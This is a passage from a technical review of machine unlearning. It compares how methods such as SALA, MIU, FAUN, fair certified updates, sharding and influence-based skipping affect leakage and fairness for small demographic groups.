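The proof limits the gap between the distributions of a record's signal over many runs of unlearning and over many runs of retraining. The gap is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It is at most about 0.10 if the signals follow bell curves, the targets are exact, the random shifts are unrelated to the remaining errors, and the record lands within its band in at least 95% of runs. An attacker who saw only this signal could then correctly tell a forgotten record from a never-seen one at most 55% of the time,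 compared with 50% for guessing.

However, the proof requires each record to land within its band in 95% of runs, whereas the stopping rule checks only that 95% of records do so in one run. With 1,000 deletion requests, 50 records could miss their bands, and all 50 could come from Welsh speakers. The check on hard records makes this less likely. If 200 records counted as hard, for example, no more than ten of them could miss. A developer could also require 95% within each group, but that would need group labels.

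The test of SALA used CIFAR-10, with a random 20% of the images as the forget set. Unlike the ordinary attack, RULI accounts for unlearning.

| Method | Average gap from retraining | Ordinary attack correct | RULI correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.06 | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| SCRUB | 0.36 | 52.2% | 68.7% |
| SalUn | 0.90 | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| SalUn with SALA | 0.14 | 52.4% | 52.2% |

SALA's benefit is very large when measured with RULI, but an auditor who used only the ordinary attack would have seen none. SALA also reduced the damage to other records, raising accuracy from 98.6% to 100% on retained images and from 92.4% to 94.4% on test images.

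The measured gap of 0.14 is above the 0.10 in the proof. Measurement error may explain part of the excess, since even retraining scored 0.06, but the average also includes any records that missed their bands.

Estimating the targets takes the most time. With shadow models, it took about 13 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 23 minutes for ordinary training. Over eight successive requests to delete 1,000 images each, SALA with shadow models took almost five times as long as retraining from scratch after each request.

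A faster version estimates the targets during the original training. It trains one model briefly on all the data, trains two copies of that model further on separate halves, and then merges them. Because each record is in only one half, the two copies supply both curves. Eight requests then took under eight minutes in total, compared with 164 minutes for retraining. In the main test, RULI's guesses against this version were correct 56% of the time.

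One weakness is that both copies train on every record during the first stage, so neither is truly a model that never saw a given record. This stage made the estimates more accurate on average, but a rare record might leave a trace that raises its target, which is supposed to reflect a model never trained on that record. The paper reports no results by group, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

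### Removing information about the group

SALA steers each record towards what retraining would produce, so if most deletion requests come from one group, it would tend to reproduce any bias that retraining creates. Two other methods are designed to prevent that bias.

MIU, which De Min and colleagues published in 2025, reduces the mutual information between a model's internal features and people's groups. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. If half of the people are older, it is one bit when the features reveal exactly which ones, and zero when the features are unrelated to age.

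MIU requires the developer to know each person's group during unlearning, which *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, a paper De Min co-wrote, calls highly impractical. The paper proposes FAUN (Fair Activation UNlearning), which needs no group labels.

For each person to be forgotten, FAUN calculates how the network's average activation for that person differs from its average for the retained people. It adds this difference to a retained person's activations, making them resemble the forgotten person's, and trains the network to still give the retained person's correct answers. After many repetitions, activations that resemble the forgotten person's no longer lead to that person's details.

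On its own, this procedure can also change what the model associates with the forgotten person's group. FAUN therefore uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which activations vary across the training data. Suppose the forget set's average differs from the overall average by (3.0, 0.2, 0.1) along three of these directions. Because the first number is large, the first direction probably reflects what the forgotten people have in common, so FAUN drops it. If a forgotten person differs from the average retained person by (3.1, 0.9, −0.5), FAUN uses only (0, 0.9, −0.5).

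The paper tested both methods on its FAIRGET benchmark of fictitious people, deleting half of one group at a time. In the table, a smaller parity gap means more equal predictions inside and outside the group. The last three columns show the percentage of questions about forgotten people that the model still answered correctly. Retrained models answered 17% to 18% of these questions correctly.

| Model and deleted group | Parity gap, retrained | Parity gap, MIU | Parity gap, SimNPO | Parity gap, FAUN | Correct, MIU | Correct, SimNPO | Correct, FAUN |
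|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, right-wing men | 30.42 | 13.62 | 6.61 | 0.18 | 16.9 | 42.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen, adults with low net worth | 17.65 | 11.70 | 7.30 | 7.10 | 22.2 | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| Idefics3, right-wing men | 22.00 | 8.49 | 25.19 | 1.02 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 29.8 |
| Idefics3, adults with low net worth | 12.99 | 12.80 | 4.90 | 6.35 | 53.8 | 33.7 | 32.0 |

The paper's introduction contrasts a gap of 6.35 points for FAUN with 25.19 for SimNPO, but these figures come from different forget sets. On the same model, the gap for right-wing men was 1.02 points with FAUN and 25.19 with SimNPO, while the gap for adults with low net worth was 6.35 with FAUN and 4.90 with SimNPO. FAUN therefore had a clear advantage only for right-wing men. Small differences mean little here, because even the original models, trained on balanced data, had gaps of up to 7.1 points for these two groups.

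Removing the group direction seems to cause the improvement. When half of the right-wing men were deleted from Qwen, the gap was 23.32 points without that step and 18.28 with a simpler form of principal component analysis.

FAUN assumes that one group dominates the requests. If two groups supplied equal shares, their directions might partly cancel in the average, and FAUN could drop the wrong directions. It still helped when right-wing men made up 75% of the forget set: the gap was 8.15 points with FAUN and 20.22 with SimNPO.

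Neither FAUN nor MIU removed the forgotten records as thoroughly as retraining did. In this benchmark's membership test, a higher AUC is better, up to the retrained model's value of 0.62 to 0.65. FAUN scored between 0.53 and 0.56, about the same as SimNPO. MIU scored between 0.30 and 0.41, so the forgotten records looked more like training data than the retained ones did. On Qwen, MIU suppressed almost as many correct answers as retraining, so checking only the answers would have missed this problem.

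FAUN fell short of the retrained model's AUC by the same amount for both groups, 0.10 on Qwen and 0.08 on Idefics3. SimNPO's shortfalls were nearly as even, so FAUN had little unevenness in leakage to correct. The benchmark is also balanced by design, so it can't show what would happen to a rare group.

FAUN removes the group direction only from the changes it makes during unlearning. Removing such a direction from the model itself can do more damage. When Haruna and colleagues did this to CLIP, a measure they call demographic parity improved from 0.73 to 0.53. These values match the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. The gap shrank because accuracy fell sharply for young women, the best-served group. Accuracy also fell for the worst-served group, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean that any group is better off.

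### Making the retrained reference fair

MIU and FAUN aim for fairer predictions than the retrained reference would make. An earlier method avoids this conflict by including fairness in the training itself, so that the reference is also fair. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, add a penalty to the loss of a logistic regression model. It compares every person in one group with every person in the other:

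penalty = (average over all pairs of [score of person 1 − score of person 2 if their labels match, otherwise 0])².

The penalty is small when people with the same true outcome get similar scores on average in both groups. But the penalty makes deletion harder, because each record appears in many pairs. With 900 people in the majority and 100 in the minority, there are 90,000 pairs. Deleting one minority record removes 900 of them, while deleting one majority record removes 100.

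The update accounts for those pairs in a single step:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ.

Here Δ combines the deleted record's effect on the ordinary loss with the change in the penalty when its pairs are removed. H describes the curvature of the loss and determines how far each weight should move. Before training, the developer adds random noise to the loss. This noise hides the small difference that remains between the updated model and a retrained one. The method was 2 to 20 times as fast as retraining.

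Oesterling and colleagues tested it on criminal-justice, income and school records, with race as the group. They measured fairness by the difference in error rates between groups. Suppose a model correctly identifies 70% of high earners in one group and 60% in the other, and wrongly labels as high earners 10% of the remaining people in the first group and 14% in the second. The differences are 10 and 4 points, so the score is their average, 7 points.

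When the researchers deleted only minority records, the new method closely matched fair retraining on the criminal-justice and school data, and largely outperformed methods without the fairness penalty. On the income data, the minority made up about 10% of the records, so the deletions left almost nobody in the group, and results varied widely even with fair retraining. A fairness penalty needs enough remaining members to estimate how the model treats the group. When the researchers deleted majority records instead, the method was consistently fairer than the alternatives on all three datasets.

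The researchers relied on their proof to show that the records were gone and did not attack the unlearned models. The proof covers simple convex models, and the method needs group labels. The method is mainly useful as an early demonstration that a developer can sometimes both match the reference and treat groups fairly.

### The same guarantee for every record

Exact unlearning leaves no trace of any deleted record, whichever group it comes from. Certified unlearning limits the trace. As Sarmasarkar and colleagues define it, the limit must hold for every possible forget set, so it is the same whether a deleted recording is in English or Welsh. Leakage can still differ between groups below that limit.

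Some guarantees cover only one deletion at a time and weaken when many related records are deleted together. In differential privacy, ε grows in proportion to the number of records. For 20 Welsh recordings with an ε of 0.1 each, the combined ε is 2, which allows some outcomes to be up to 7.4 times as likely as they would be without the recordings.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure accuracy. The definition compares the unlearned model with one produced by some reference procedure that uses only the retain set, and that procedure need not be ordinary retraining. A model that didn't depend on its training data at all would meet the guarantee perfectly and be useless. A developer's model can therefore meet the guarantee and still work badly for Welsh speakers.

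Large networks are difficult to certify because most proofs require a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Some methods also need the curvature matrix H, which has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights. The few proofs that cover neural networks rely on added noise and can have other restrictions. For example, the proof for rewind-to-delete applies only when every training step uses the whole dataset, but developers normally train large models in small batches.

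Noise can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 English recordings and 20 Welsh ones, and the developer limits each recording's effect on the weights to 1. For features that the recordings in each language share, the combined effect can reach 1,000 for English but only 20 for Welsh. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 is 1% of the English maximum and 50% of the Welsh maximum. The limit can also widen the gap. An unusual Welsh recording that would have had an effect of 5 loses four fifths of it, while an English recording with an effect of 1 loses nothing.

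Oesterling and colleagues cite evidence of this from differentially private training, which uses both limits and noise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that such training affects accuracy unequally, and Esipova and colleagues linked the disparity in 2022 to the limits distorting the direction of updates. Certified unlearning that uses similar limits and noise could have the same effect, but the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues doesn't report results by group. Noise also doesn't necessarily make leakage more even, since Langevin unlearning reduced leakage by similar proportions for common and rare emails.

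Exact unlearning by sharding avoids the noise but can also harm small groups. If a developer spreads 20 Welsh recordings across 20 shards, each small model trains on an average of one. According to Oesterling and colleagues, a 2023 study by Koch and Soll found that SISA harms minority classes. Zhang and colleagues reported more favourable fairness results for SISA, but they used a version that groups data from people likely to request deletion into the same shards. The way a developer divides the data may therefore decide whether sharding helps or harms a group.

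### Whose requests could a developer skip?

In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose not unlearning records that barely affected the model. They rank the training records by estimated influence and leave the lowest-ranked ones out of both the forget set and the retain set before running an unlearning method. This cut running time by up to about 50%.

Average privacy results hardly changed. With one leading method on CIFAR-10, a loss-based attack was right 50.9% of the time after full unlearning and 50.7% after the researchers skipped the 60% of forgotten records with the least influence. But this attack used a single attacker for all records, and attacks of that kind missed much of the leakage in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues. A stricter measure that compares 20 unlearned models with 20 retrained ones record by record also showed no clear difference,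 although the published score averages over records.

Most skipped requests would probably be for typical records from large groups. On CIFAR-10, low-influence images were most common among planes, cars, ships and trucks, and less common among cats, deer and horses. On CIFAR-100, where each class has far fewer images, the researchers could skip fewer images before accuracy suffered. If the same pattern held for speech, a company would process most Welsh requests and skip many English ones. That could reduce the difference in leakage, because the skipped records would have left the smallest traces.

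The choice of influence measure could reverse this pattern. For their unlearning experiments, Kleiman and colleagues measured a record's average influence on a random sample of test data. Suppose 1% of the test recordings are Welsh and the rest are English, and one Welsh training recording raises accuracy on the Welsh ones by 20 percentage points without affecting the English ones. Its average influence is 0.2 points, which is lower than that of an English recording that raises accuracy on the English ones by only 0.3 points, so the company would skip the Welsh request first. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of test images in each class, so this problem couldn't appear in their experiments. Measuring each record's influence on the model's response to that same record would avoid it.

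People who ask for deletion together could also lose out. If 100 speakers recorded the same dialect phrase, each recording would have low influence, because removing it would change little when the model learns the same thing from the other 99. If all 100 asked for deletion and the company skipped every request, the model would keep everything it had learned from them. Kleiman and colleagues prove that their estimates are accurate only for sufficiently small forget sets, and they didn't test demographic groups.

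Skipping low-influence records may not save time overall, either. On CIFAR-10, the slowest way of estimating influence took about seven hours. Skipping 60% of the low-influence records saved an average of 20 seconds when the researchers deleted a whole class, so it would take about 1,260 such deletions to make up for the seven hours. A simpler estimate, based on gradients that the developer saves during training, takes almost no extra time.

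### Which remedies have group results?

| Remedy | What it needs | What it addresses | Leakage compared between groups? | Accuracy or predictions compared between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALA | Each record's expected signals | Under-unlearning, over-unlearning and over-forgetting | No | No |
| MIU | Group labels | Bias from skewed requests | Only between separate forget sets | Yes |
| FAUN | Activations and one dominant group | Bias from skewed requests | Only between separate forget sets | Yes |
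| Fair update | Group labels and a convex model | Under-unlearning and unequal error rates | No, relies on a proof | Yes |
| SISA | Sharding before training | Under-unlearning | Not needed, since removal is exact | Yes |
| Certified unlearning | A proof that covers the model, usually with noise | Under-unlearning | No | Only in related work on private training |
| Skipping low-influence records | Influence estimates | Running time | No | No, only counts of skipped records by class |

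A developer might be able to combine some of these methods. SALA takes its targets from shadow models, so training those models with a fairness penalty could steer each record towards a fair reference. This would require group labels and many extra training runs, and the penalty would still be unreliable for a group with few members left.
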